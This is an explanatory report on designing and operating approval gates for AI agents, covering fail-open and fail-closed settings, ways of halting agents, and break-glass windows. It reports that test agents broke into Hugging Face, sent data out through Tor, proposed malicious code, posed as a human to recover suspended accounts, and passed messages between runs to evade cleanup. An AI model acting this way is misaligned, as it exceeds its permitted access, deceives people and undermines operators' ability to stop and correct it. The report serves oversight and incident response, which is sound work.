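Engineers had also lost their normal and backup network access, along with many of their repair tools, so Facebook sent people to the data centres. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, and activating the secure access procedures took extra time. Data Center Dynamics adds that employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's own login system. Facebook doesn't say how much of the outage was due to these obstacles, but it considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

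On 18 November 2025, a protective component caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The component scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A change in database permissions more than doubled the number of entries in its configuration file, which exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software. Visitors saw error pages even though the websites themselves were working.

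In an older version of the software, the module kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that block bots would have turned away real people. This failure is harder to plan for than a crash, because a rule for when the gate returns no result never takes effect if the gate keeps returning worthless ones.

Login checks failed closed during the outage, so they let no unauthorised person in. But many customers couldn't reach the dashboard to change their settings, because its login page depended on another protective check that was down. Engineers reduced the damage at 13:05 by moving two services to an older version of the software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

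A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reported that the company's security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, both in this outage and in another on 5 December. Some internal systems also depended on others that were down. The first explanation doesn't mention staff losing access, and neither document estimates the time lost.

In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. Only a handful of people had previously had emergency access, and Cloudflare tested the wider arrangement in a drill with more than 200 staff. It also now introduces most configuration changes gradually and reverses them if monitoring shows a problem. The payments company could introduce new gate rules the same way, starting with one agent.

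Neither company's account involves an AI agent, but an agent's gate could fail in similar ways. If engineers log in through the same identity service that the gate uses, one fault can stop the agent and lock out the people who would otherwise do its work by hand. Cloudflare's remedy is a good precedent for giving those engineers a second way in, but not for letting an agent act unchecked, because Cloudflare kept an authorisation step and gave the access to people.

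The two cases also can't show whether safeguards add more downtime than they prevent. Outages that a safeguard prolongs lead to public explanations, but when an audit tool stops a bad command, there is no outage to explain.

### Failing open or closed

A gate fails open if actions proceed when it can't respond, and fails closed if they stop. Cloudflare's software now tries to "fail stale" first, which means it keeps using the last configuration that worked. If that is impossible, the company chooses between open and closed case by case. It chose open for its bot scores because letting in some bots does less harm than turning away every visitor.

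If the gate fails open, ordinary refund errors cost little on average, but an attack could cost far more. An agent that proposes 100 refunds an hour, each for 35 euros, will send about 72 during the gate's 43 minutes of monthly downtime. If one in a hundred is wrong, the expected loss is about 25 euros. But the gate also enforces the refund limit, so during an outage one planted comment could lead the agent to send 5,000 euros to a new account. Attackers could also choose when the outage happens by overloading the gate with borderline calls. If the gate fails closed, the same attack delays refunds but doesn't release any money.

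Failing closed can do harm too, for example by blocking the checkout restart or the rotation of a leaked password. A single setting for the whole gate will therefore be wrong for some actions, and the company should choose by verdict tier:

| Default verdict | Example | If the gate cannot answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, changes nothing | Reading service logs | Open, with a record | The repair may depend on the logs |
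| Allow, easily reversed | Restarting one service | Last known rules, one restart per service | Delay may cost more than a needless restart |
| Allow up to a limit | Refund of 35 euros | Closed | The customer can wait, but the money may not come back |
| Hold | Refund of 1,840 euros, credential rotation | Closed, with an alert to someone who can act by hand | The action needed a person's judgement anyway |
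| Hard deny | Dropping the payments database | Closed | An outage does not make it acceptable |

Logs that may contain passwords or customer data belong in a stricter tier. The second row works for restarts because the rules about them seldom change, but it would be unsafe for rotations, where the relevant rule may be only five minutes old.

The enforcement point has to apply these settings while the decision point is down, so it needs its own list of tools, tiers and simple limits. A long failure may require a break-glass window, but only if the enforcement point is still running or can be restarted. When the gate recovers, the waiting calls may all arrive at once, as Cloudflare's logins did, so the gate should release them gradually and check each against current rules.

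The software can also behave differently from its documented settings. For example, a connector might try the gate three times and then send the call anyway. Wang warns against this kind of fail-open fallback hidden in ordinary retry code, and recommends stopping the gate to see whether protected actions still get through. The tester should also try to reach the target directly with the agent's credentials. At the payments company, the same test can show whether the agent can still read logs and whether an engineer can restart the checkout by hand.

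## How do operators halt an agent during an incident?

If the payments company's agent starts refunding customers who paid the right amount, the engineer on duty can halt the refunds in four ways, all of which leave the approval gate on. She can take away the agent's permission to send refunds, pause the whole agent, revoke its credentials, or stop every agent of the same kind.

### Four degrees of halt

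Suppose the agent is also halfway through rotating a database credential and has handed some of the refunds to a sub-agent, a second agent working on its behalf.

| Halt | Calls already sent | Sub-agents | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permissions | Finish | Lose the same permission, if the gate checks the whole chain of delegation | Continues, unless it needs the missing permission |
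| Pause the agent | Finish | Carry on, unless the pause covers them | Stops between two steps and can resume |
| Revoke its credentials | Usually finish | Stop if they use the same credentials | Stops, and the agent can neither complete nor reverse it |
| Stop the whole class | Finish | Stop if they belong to the class | Stops in many places at once |

None of these halts cancels a call that has already left the gate. If the payment processor has accepted a refund, the money still goes out. The engineer therefore needs the gate's list of calls with no recorded outcome, and somebody has to check each one with the processor before anyone retries it.

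Narrowing an agent's permissions keeps the most work going. Its effect on a sub-agent depends on how the gate determines the sub-agent's authority. In Tallam's architecture, an agent has only the permissions that everyone in its chain of delegation holds, and only until they expire. Suppose the main agent may read logs, restart services and send refunds, and has delegated the last two to a sub-agent. Removing the main agent's permission to send refunds then leaves the sub-agent able only to restart services. This takes effect immediately only if the gate checks the main agent's current permissions at every call. If the gate relies on a signed copy of the permissions made at delegation, the sub-agent can keep sending refunds until that copy expires.

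Pausing an agent preserves its working memory, which helps investigators and lets the agent resume later. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, a playbook for security teams, instructs responders to copy and freeze the agent's full context, including any documents it retrieved. Sub-agents often run as separate processes, so if operators pause only the main agent, a sub-agent may keep working, for example by issuing a list of refunds.

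When an operator revokes a credential, the target database or processor refuses the login, even if the agent has found a way around the gate. But an operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

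An agent that is still running may also try to get its access back. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, GitHub suspended accounts that agents had opened. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, an agent then posed as a human in an appeal. The engineer should therefore pause the agent as well as revoke its credentials.

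Stopping the whole class of agents makes sense when the others probably share the fault because they use the same model, instructions or memory. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so ending only the first agent's run would not have ended the activity. Securight also recommends marking everything the agent wrote to shared memory as untrusted and configuring the programs that coordinate other agents to reject its messages.

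### Graded restriction or one simple stop

Stopping an agent suddenly can cause a second incident. Suppose the agent has changed the database password but has updated only six of the fourteen services that use it. If the engineer halts it there and does nothing else, the other eight will lose their connection when the old password expires. The same problem affects robots, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives a dropped object as an example of why a robot needs a planned recovery as well as an interruption. The EU AI Act's stop requirement for high-risk systems also refers to a halt "in a safe state".

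Mild halts also let an operator act on weaker evidence. If a halt costs S and would prevent a loss of H when the agent is out of control, it is worthwhile once the probability that the agent is out of control exceeds S / H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss would be 10,000 euros, a short pause costs 20 euros in delayed work, and a full shutdown costs 400 euros including the clean-up. An engineer who can pause the agent should do so once the probability exceeds 0.2%. If she can only shut it down fully, she should wait until the probability exceeds 4%, and by then the agent may have done the damage.

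However, having four kinds of halt means that operators must choose between them in an emergency, when people choose slowly and sometimes badly. Each kind also needs its own tested procedure, and the engineer has to work out what the agent can still do under it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff trying to fix the fault removed new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. The episode lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million.

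Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses, so the same function covers partial and total stops. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would not know which orders to cancel in a partial stop. The kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to deal with the positions they leave.

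The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires controls that block orders above preset limits, though it doesn't mention a kill switch by name. With some exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these limits, so a client whose program is malfunctioning can't loosen them.

The payments company could follow the EU model by giving everyone on duty one button that pauses the agent and all its sub-agents at the gate, blocking every action except reading. The incident lead could then restore some permissions, revoke credentials or extend the stop to other agents. An engineer, or a fixed script tested in advance, would complete or reverse the rotation. The halted agent shouldn't do this itself, because nobody yet knows what is wrong with it.

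### Stop time against harm time

A halt works only if it takes effect before the harm. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of 2026 agent incidents, Raftari (2026) proposes that operators compare the shortest observed time in which an agent can do harm with the time needed for the alert, the decision and the stop. They would measure the time needed to halt under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once.

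Suppose the engineer reads the alarm after three minutes, decides after another four, and presses the button. The stop takes effect within a minute and she confirms it two minutes later, ten minutes after the alarm. If the agent sends a wrong refund of 35 euros every minute, the company loses about 350 euros, which it can bear. But if the agent destroys a password that fourteen services still use, the harm takes a second. No person can stop that in time, so the gate has to hold that action for approval before it runs. Raftari draws the same conclusion for consequential actions in general.

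Where the harm builds up gradually, the company can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept:

unreviewed spending per minute × minutes from alarm to confirmed stop ≤ acceptable loss.

If stopping the agents takes ten minutes from the alarm and the acceptable loss is 500 euros, the agents may together spend 50 euros a minute without review. The limit has to be shared, because ten agents each allowed 50 euros a minute could lose 5,000 euros in that time. This calculation leaves out anything the agents did before the alarm.

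The engineer should confirm the stop outside the agent's own console. "Stopped" may mean only that the console has sent the command, while a queue still holds calls or a sub-agent is running on another machine. She can check the payment processor for new refunds, the credential store for recent use, and the network for traffic from the agent's machines. She also has to watch for longer than the usual gap between actions, which means more than a minute if the agent sends one refund a minute.

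Raftari adds that the kill mechanism and the logs must run on infrastructure and under identities that the agent cannot access. Otherwise a capable agent might interfere with the shutdown or with the evidence that it worked. Regular drills should therefore include confirming that the agent has stopped, and should measure the time from the alarm to that confirmation.

### The halts of July 2026

AISI acted quickly once it was alerted on 28 July 2026. That morning (at 10:56, according to Herald Business), its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what followed. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related tests and disabled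 internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, adds that the models involved were off limits across the organisation by the afternoon.

An hour is a short response time, given that it included finding out what had happened. But the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, up to three days earlier, so halving the response time would have changed little. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and partly credits a software maintainer who refused the malicious code. Stopping the runs did not remove the material left on GitHub, which AISI and GitHub then had to remove together.

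OpenAI had an earlier warning and did not use it. Raftari reconstructs the sequence, mainly from the company's own reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring detects agents scanning for open network ports, but the test continues |
| Early July | After an outage, responders remove compromised software and revoke credentials, and tests later resume |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
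| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its internal systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in |

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended and too late for even an instant halt to stop it. On 27 June, there were still 13 days left to prevent it. The company concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

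That judgement has the benefit of hindsight, as OpenAI says. Agents in a hacking test scan ports as part of the task, so someone who saw one scan could reasonably have let it pass. According to Raftari, the company had signals but no rule requiring a stop in response to them. The later signs, such as unauthorised administrative access and an outage, were much harder to read as ordinary test behaviour.

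According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company also responded to the discovery by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the added urgency to the incident and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. The pause was a precaution about future models and could not contain damage that the agents involved in the incident had already done.

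### Who, or what, may order a halt

The people closest to the agent often see only part of an incident. Raftari notes that in the OpenAI case, evaluation, research infrastructure and corporate security each had some of the evidence. He recommends a named incident commander and an on-call team that can halt all related runs, whichever department owns them. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to centralise its incident response. Raftari hypothesises that central command and prewritten stop rules will shorten the time from detection to containment, but he hasn't tested this.

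The EU's trading rules similarly require that compliance staff, who do not trade, either have direct access to the kill switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does. This is a precedent for letting the payments company's fraud team order a halt without first persuading the agent's owner. The company should also make clear that nobody will get in trouble for ordering a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

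Automatic triggers, or breakers, save the minutes somebody would need to read an alarm and decide what to do. Raftari proposes two thresholds on the estimated probability that an agent is about to cross a boundary. The system pauses the agent for independent review if the estimate passes the lower threshold, and blocks the action and ends all related runs if it passes the higher one. The estimate draws on repeated failure at the task, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, changes in privileges and loss of monitoring. The operator must set both thresholds before the run starts, which removes the temptation to explain away a warning in the middle of a costly test.

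A simple counter may be more dependable than an estimated probability. Under Article 15 of the EU trading regulation, a firm has to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat its strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system shuts down until a designated staff member turns it back on. The payments company could pause its agent after 20 refunds in ten minutes, or after three denied credential rotations. On the night of the double charges, legitimate refunds would also trigger this pause, unless finance had already approved the list. Attackers could also trigger it deliberately to take the agent out of service, but that would harm the company less than letting them control the agent.

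Breakers that depend on detecting bad behaviour will miss some of it. Qin and colleagues tested an outside monitoring layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. When conditions changed during a task, the robot unsafely carried on in 22.2% of cases with the layer, compared with 100% without it. Systems that checked actions only before execution detected none of these problems. The result supports monitoring an agent while it works, though it comes from a simulation.

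Agents sometimes stop on their own. Google told reporters that its Gemini model did so in all three cases where it entered real organisations' systems during a test. But, as Raftari points out, it stopped only after gaining access, so the operator can't count this as a control.

### Who decides on resumption, and when

OpenAI's experience in early July shows the danger of restarting too soon. The responders had fixed the immediate fault by removing the compromised software and revoking the credentials, but they did not yet understand how separate runs were sharing what they learned. After the rebuild, the agents found another way to leave each other messages, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Raftari therefore requires, before agents resume, that the new controls address the cause and that they hold up in a supervised test in which somebody tries to defeat them.

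Another OpenAI case comes closer to this standard. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into adversarial tests, trained the model to be less inclined to take unwanted actions without permission, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions.

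Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI also replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. A replay can show that the model no longer makes a known mistake, but not how it will behave in a new situation. That is a good reason to restore access gradually and keep monitoring the model.

AISI paused its highest-risk tests and publicly committed to three changes as conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had taken AISI an hour to halt the tests and about nine weeks to be ready to resume. A payments company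 can't delay refunds that long, so it needs staff who can do the agent's essential work by hand.

The investigation also has to cover everything the agent did. Raftari reports that Anthropic's review of 141,006 test sessions missed an incident from January, which the company found only when it examined sessions the review had left out. Before a restart, somebody should compare the number of sessions reviewed with the number the platform ran.

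Fewer people should be able to resume an agent than to halt it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. The agent's owner knows its work best but also has the strongest reason to want it restarted, so the security lead should have to agree. After a serious incident, outsiders can check the company's account. OpenAI (2026) had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its Hugging Face review, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

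Before the agent sends refunds again, the payments company's security lead and head of finance could require that engineers find why it misread the logs and confirm that a test with the same logs now gives the right result. Finance would have to match every refund from that night against the processor's records, and someone would have to complete or reverse the credential rotation. All approvals from before the halt would also have to lapse, so that the agent has to propose any waiting action again. The agent could then start with reading logs, move on to restarts after a quiet day, and get its refund limit back last.

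## When may operators switch the gate off?

An operator has a good case for lifting some of the gate's checks when part of the gate has failed, the failure is blocking an urgent repair, and people can't do the repair fast enough by hand. A denial from a working gate doesn't meet that test, however urgent the job is. If the rule behind the denial is wrong, the operator should correct the rule or restore its last good version, and leave the gate on.

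During a break-glass window, a careful operator lifts one check for one kind of action and leaves the other checks in place, so "switching the gate off" is a misleading name for it.

### A 30-minute window at 02:00

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the payments company runs 40 copies of its payment service on different machines. The agent may restart most services on its own, but it needs a person's approval to restart a copy of the payment service, because a restart cuts off the payments that copy is handling. At 02:00 the approval service crashes. At about the same time, a fault in the night's software release makes each copy hang after roughly 20 minutes of work, and payments begin to fail. The agent finds the hung copies and proposes to restart them, but the gate holds every call and nobody can approve them.

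An engineer can restart a copy by hand in about two minutes, but it then works for only 20 minutes. She can therefore keep at most about ten of the 40 copies running, and doing so leaves her no time to look for the fault. The agent could keep nearly all of them running.

The company wrote its rules for such a night in advance. They cover eight points:

| Part of the window | General rule | At 02:00 |
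|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Part of the gate has failed, and the failure is prolonging harm | The approval service is down and payments are failing |
| Who opens it | Two people in named roles, never the agent | The incident lead and the security engineer on call |
| Checks lifted | The fewest that unblock the repair | A person's approval for restarts of the payment service |
| Hard denies | All stay | The agent still can't drop the payments database |
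| Duration | A fixed end | 30 minutes |
| Replacement for the lifted check | An automatic check, a cap and a person watching | Only hung copies, four at a time, 100 restarts in all |
| Closing | Automatic, at the end time or when the trigger has gone | 02:38, or as soon as the approval service works again |
| Review | Someone who neither opened the window nor worked on the repair | The head of risk, the next working day |

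At 02:08 the two staff open the window. They can't use the approval service, so each signs the request with a hardware key, and the enforcement point checks both signatures against a list that it stores locally. The request might look like this:

```json
{
  "window": "bg-17",
  "opened_at": "2026-10-06T02:08:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-06T02:38:00Z",
  "lifts": ["human_approval"],
  "action": "restart",
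  "resource": "payment-service",
  "conditions": {
    "target_status": "hung",
    "max_at_once": 4,
    "max_total": 100
  },
  "signed_by": ["incident-lead", "security-on-call"]
}
```

The enforcement point rejects any request that goes beyond the company's emergency rules, even with two valid signatures. Tired operators can therefore switch the gate off quickly within those narrow limits, but they can't loosen the limits on the spot.

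An approver would mainly have checked whether each copy had really hung. The gate instead uses the company's monitoring system to check this automatically before every restart, so planted text can't get the agent to restart healthy copies. About 16 copies have hung by 02:08, and up to 60 more will hang in the next half hour, so the cap of 100 leaves some room. Restarting at most four copies at a time protects the rest if the monitoring system is wrong. The security engineer watches the restarts and can halt the agent.

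A rough calculation supports the decision. Say each working copy earns the company 5 euros a minute. If one engineer restarts copies by hand, the 30 idle ones cost 150 euros a minute, or 4,500 euros in half an hour. In the same time the agent might make 76 restarts. If one in 50 is a mistake that costs 50 euros, and an approver would have caught half of the mistakes, lifting her approval costs

76 × 0.02 × 50 × 0.5 = 38 euros.

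Even if that estimate were 50 times too low, the window would be worth opening.

If operators switched the gate off for refunds as well as for restarts of hung copies, a single unchecked call could pay a thief. Limiting the time to ten minutes would do little to reduce that risk, but keeping the gate on for refunds would remove it. An attacker might even crash the approval service in the hope that somebody switches the gate off for many kinds of action. He would gain almost nothing if it were off only for restarts.

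The approval service recovers at 02:31, so the window closes seven minutes early. The payment copies are still hanging, and two requests a minute would overwhelm any approver, so the security engineer uses the ordinary route to issue a standing approval for restarting hung copies until 06:00. If the approval service had stayed down, extending the window at 02:38 would have required new signatures, including one from someone who had not been working on the incident.

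The next day, the reviewer compares the restarts with the monitoring records. She also considers whether the company needed a window at all, and it probably didn't. If the policy had let the agent restart any copy that the monitoring system reports as hung, the gate would have allowed those restarts without human approval. The company should adopt that rule so that it doesn't need another window if the same fault recurs.

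### Two published designs for agents

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reserves emergency overrides for human operators. The broker is a gate that holds all the credentials for changing production systems, and it normally makes a change only with a signed certificate for that exact change. In an emergency, an operator can sign an override request under a separate policy. The broker checks the signature against administrative keys and makes the change only if the emergency policy covers it. Each override also triggers an alert.

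The emergency identities share no credentials with the agents, so an agent that has read planted text can't use them. He and Yu consider that a staff member might sign a malicious override, and they treat local operators as untrusted. They don't mention requiring a second signature, which would be sensible.

The override also passes through the broker, so it helps with the failures that He and Yu name, such as a network outage or a lost connection to the service that tracks revoked certificates, but not if the broker itself is down. For a broker failure, the company needs a few emergency accounts that its systems accept directly, with the keys locked away and tested regularly.

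He and Yu ran 1,000 cases of each of nine attacks and faults, including replayed certificates and changed targets, and the prototype blocked them all. None of the nine involved an emergency override, so the tests don't show how well the override path works.

Temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so one that the gate obtains at 02:37 still works at 02:51, even if the window ends at 02:38. The gate should not share the credential and should stop using it when the window closes. The prototype can also cancel unused permissions by raising a shared counter. Each certificate carries the counter's value at the time of signing, and raising the counter invalidates all older certificates. In the tests, the broker was rejecting every old certificate within 5.2 seconds.

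Approvals granted before the window also need to be re-evaluated. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a permission lapses when a recorded fact it was based on changes, and restoring the old value doesn't reinstate the permission.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, also by He and Yu, does cover emergency requests from agents. It treats an emergency as calling for a different approval policy, "not a bypass". The number or mix of evaluators may change, but each request still needs a structured justification, a credential for that action alone, a record and a later review. Emergency credentials typically lasted 120 seconds, compared with 300 for destructive actions. AWS credentials last longer than that, so the gate presumably enforces the shorter limit through its own expiry check.

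He and Yu tested this system on 10,000 artificial requests in a simulated cloud, in 50 runs of 200. Of these, 3,500 were to shut down resources, 4,500 to change configurations during a partial outage, and 2,000 for emergency actions. The system processed all 2,000 emergency requests and limited each to its exact target. Under the standing credentials used for comparison, a role could change 450 resources on average.

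The researchers constructed both the 2,000 requests and the rules for handling them, so the absence of failures shows only that the software applied those rules. He and Yu say much the same about their perfect scores. If the requests were a random sample of real emergencies, the result would suggest a failure rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. He and Yu also don't report how many of the workload's 2,400 unsafe requests were in the emergency group, so the requests counted as "processed" may include some that the system correctly refused.

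A constructed workload also leaves out the decisions that people find hard. Nobody in the test had to judge whether an emergency was real, and nobody could declare one just to avoid a queue. Each request already named its target, whereas an engineer in a real outage may restart two wrong services before finding the right one. The test can't show whether such narrow permissions would have ended an outage sooner, or how often staff would have asked for them.

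Both designs require a separate decision on each emergency action, which is safer than giving an agent a period in which it acts unchecked. The payments company should also require one for actions that come up only a few times in a night. The 02:00 window comes close to the second design, because the gate still checks each restart against the monitoring system. The window removes only the human decision, which nobody could have made 76 times in half an hour.

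### Emergency access before agents

The idea of letting people past a check and judging their actions afterwards is much older than AI agents. Dean Povey, then a security researcher in Queensland, argued for it in *Optimistic Security* (1999) and built a prototype, described in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999).

Povey gives the example of a user who comes in early to meet a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer settings. The administrator is away, and the user has no right to edit the settings file. Povey sorts actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous ones, and classes this repair as questionable. An ordinary system blocks it, but an optimistic system allows it if there is a tested way to reverse the change, and records everything an administrator would need to reverse it later.

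Povey states that the optimistic approach assumes users generally behave well and rarely need an exception, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Agents fit these assumptions badly. Planted text can make an agent act against its operator's interests, an agent can take a hundred questionable actions in the time a person takes one, and the prospect of a reprimand doesn't restrain it. The company also can't count on recovering a mistaken refund. Povey recommends strict control for financial systems because of the risk of fraud, and suggests the optimistic approach for collaborative, urgent work such as health care.

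Hospitals did adopt it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is hard to predict and that in a crisis a clinician's need for information comes before privacy. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (45 CFR 164.312). It doesn't set a time limit or specify who must approve access. Separate provisions require hospitals to record activity in their systems and regularly review the records. A payments company could adopt the same requirement to have a procedure, but it would have to write nearly all of the procedure itself.

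*How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues) describes such a procedure at a hospital in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the record system each day. When a doctor asks for a record outside her access rights, the system warns her that she may continue but that it will log what she does. The screen stays frozen until she declines or chooses a reason for continuing. If she continues, the system notifies her superiors. Ferreira and colleagues had not yet fully introduced the procedure when they wrote the paper, but they already worried that managers would receive too many notices to read.

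Staff at hospitals in Central Norway had a basic set of access rights, which they could extend when they needed another record. In March 2006 they did so more than 295,000 times, opening about 54% of 99,352 patients' records. Of the 12,258 users, 43% extended their rights, an average of about 56 times each. (*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives slightly different figures, with about half of 100,000 records and 45% of users.) Spending one minute reviewing each extension would have taken more than 4,900 hours, the monthly work of about 30 full-time auditors.

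Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined hospital access logs and concluded that staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. Nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also suggests that checking even a few per cent of the entries at a large hospital would be a very large job.

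Most of this access was probably legitimate, because nurses and doctors needed records that the ordinary rules had not given them. But anyone who wanted to read a neighbour's record could have opened it in the same way, and the log entry would have looked like thousands of others. Rostad and Edsberg did find some informative reasons in the log, and saw them as a starting point for meeting the same needs without exceptions. The payments company's reviewer does this when she turns the 02:00 window into an ordinary rule.

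Hospital medicine cabinets have a similar override, which lets nurses take a drug in urgent cases before a pharmacist has checked the order. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, several studies found that nurses also use the override when nothing is urgent. Possible causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the rules permit. Suggested remedies include getting prescriptions written on time and asking nurses for the medical reason when they override.

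A recorded reason is weak protection if people can type anything. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) instead requires evidence of the emergency. The clinician's request includes measurements from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and the system releases only the parts of the record relevant to the patient's condition. The paper tests this only in simulation, but the principle suits an agent's gate well. At 02:00 the enforcement point can confirm directly that the approval service isn't responding and that payments are failing, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's description of the emergency.

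### Emergency powers in law

Nuclear safety, aviation and police surveillance all have legal rules for setting a safeguard aside in an emergency:

| | US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | US aircraft, 14 CFR 91.3 | EU police, AI Act Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Action is immediately needed to protect the public, and no adequate permitted alternative is immediately apparent | An emergency in flight requires immediate action | A justified case of urgency |
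| Who decides | At minimum a licensed senior operator, before the action | The pilot in command | The police, where national law allows such use |
| What they may set aside | Licence conditions and technical specifications | The general flight rules in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires | The need for authorisation beforehand |
| What follows | Notice within an hour and a written report within 60 days, if the plant departed from its technical specifications | A written report, if the regulator asks for one | A request for authorisation within 24 hours, and notice to two authorities |

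(The nuclear reporting deadlines are in sections 50.72 and 50.73 of the same regulations.)

The nuclear rule's condition about alternatives is worth copying. Before opening a window, the incident lead at the payments company should consider whether an engineer can do the work by hand and whether the gate already allows another repair. Because the condition covers only alternatives that are "immediately apparent", a reviewer who finds a better solution the next morning, rested and with the logs open, shouldn't fault her for missing it.

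The nuclear rule also leaves the decision to someone whose competence the regulator has tested. A payments company has no licensed operators, but it can train the few people who may open a window and have them practise with the actual keys. The requirement to approve the action before it happens applies unchanged.

A pilot decides alone because there may be only seconds to act. Pilots also share the danger, unlike an agent or an engineer on call. The company usually has a few minutes, so it can require a second signature. It should still adopt the limits on a pilot's emergency power, which lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only the departures from the rules needed to deal with it. Reporting only on request would not be enough for an agent, since the gate can automatically notify people outside the incident team when a window opens.

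Article 5 is the closest precedent for acting before approval. It bans the police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, except to search for certain victims, missing people or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent serious threats such as a terrorist attack. Even then, a court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start first, but they must request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of every use, urgent or not.

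In urgent cases, the police can start using facial recognition before they get authorisation, but they still need it, and the limits on purpose apply from the start. A company that switches off an agent's approval gate for a window can likewise have an independent person decide afterwards whether each action was justified, and reverse the ones that weren't. This works only for actions that can be reversed. A company can't delete a payment that has reached someone else's account the way the police can delete a facial recognition result (though deleting the result doesn't undo the effects of having stopped the wrong person). Approval after the fact therefore suits restarts and temporary settings, but refunds and credential rotations should stay on hold while the gate is off.

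### Lockout or routine bypass

Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, write that too little access stops people from doing their jobs, while too much makes breaches more likely. They add that existing break-the-glass techniques leave gaps.

The case for a narrow window is that it at least keeps emergency work inside the gate, while people without one may go around it. According to Ferreira and colleagues, staff who needed a paper record in an emergency could walk into the records room and read anything there, and they could be caught only if someone saw them and became suspicious. At the payments company, an engineer with no approved way around a broken gate may paste a production password into the agent's instructions. Payments would recover, but the agent would then have a password that works without the gate, with no time limit and no list of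 permitted actions.

The Norwegian logs are the best argument against letting operators switch the gate off. Once an exception is quick and works every time, people use it for ordinary tasks, and the company loses much of its reason to fix the normal approval process. If engineers can switch the gate off temporarily whenever the approval queue is long, nobody will hire another approver. Users of coding agents already behave this way. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

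The hospital comparison has limits. A Norwegian nurse could extend her own rights alone, for one record at a time, and mostly to read. Opening a window for an agent takes two people, and the agent makes changes. Requiring a second person should make windows rarer, but an agent can do more harm during each one. Neither agent design comes with logs of real use, so nobody can tell from either how quickly windows would become routine.

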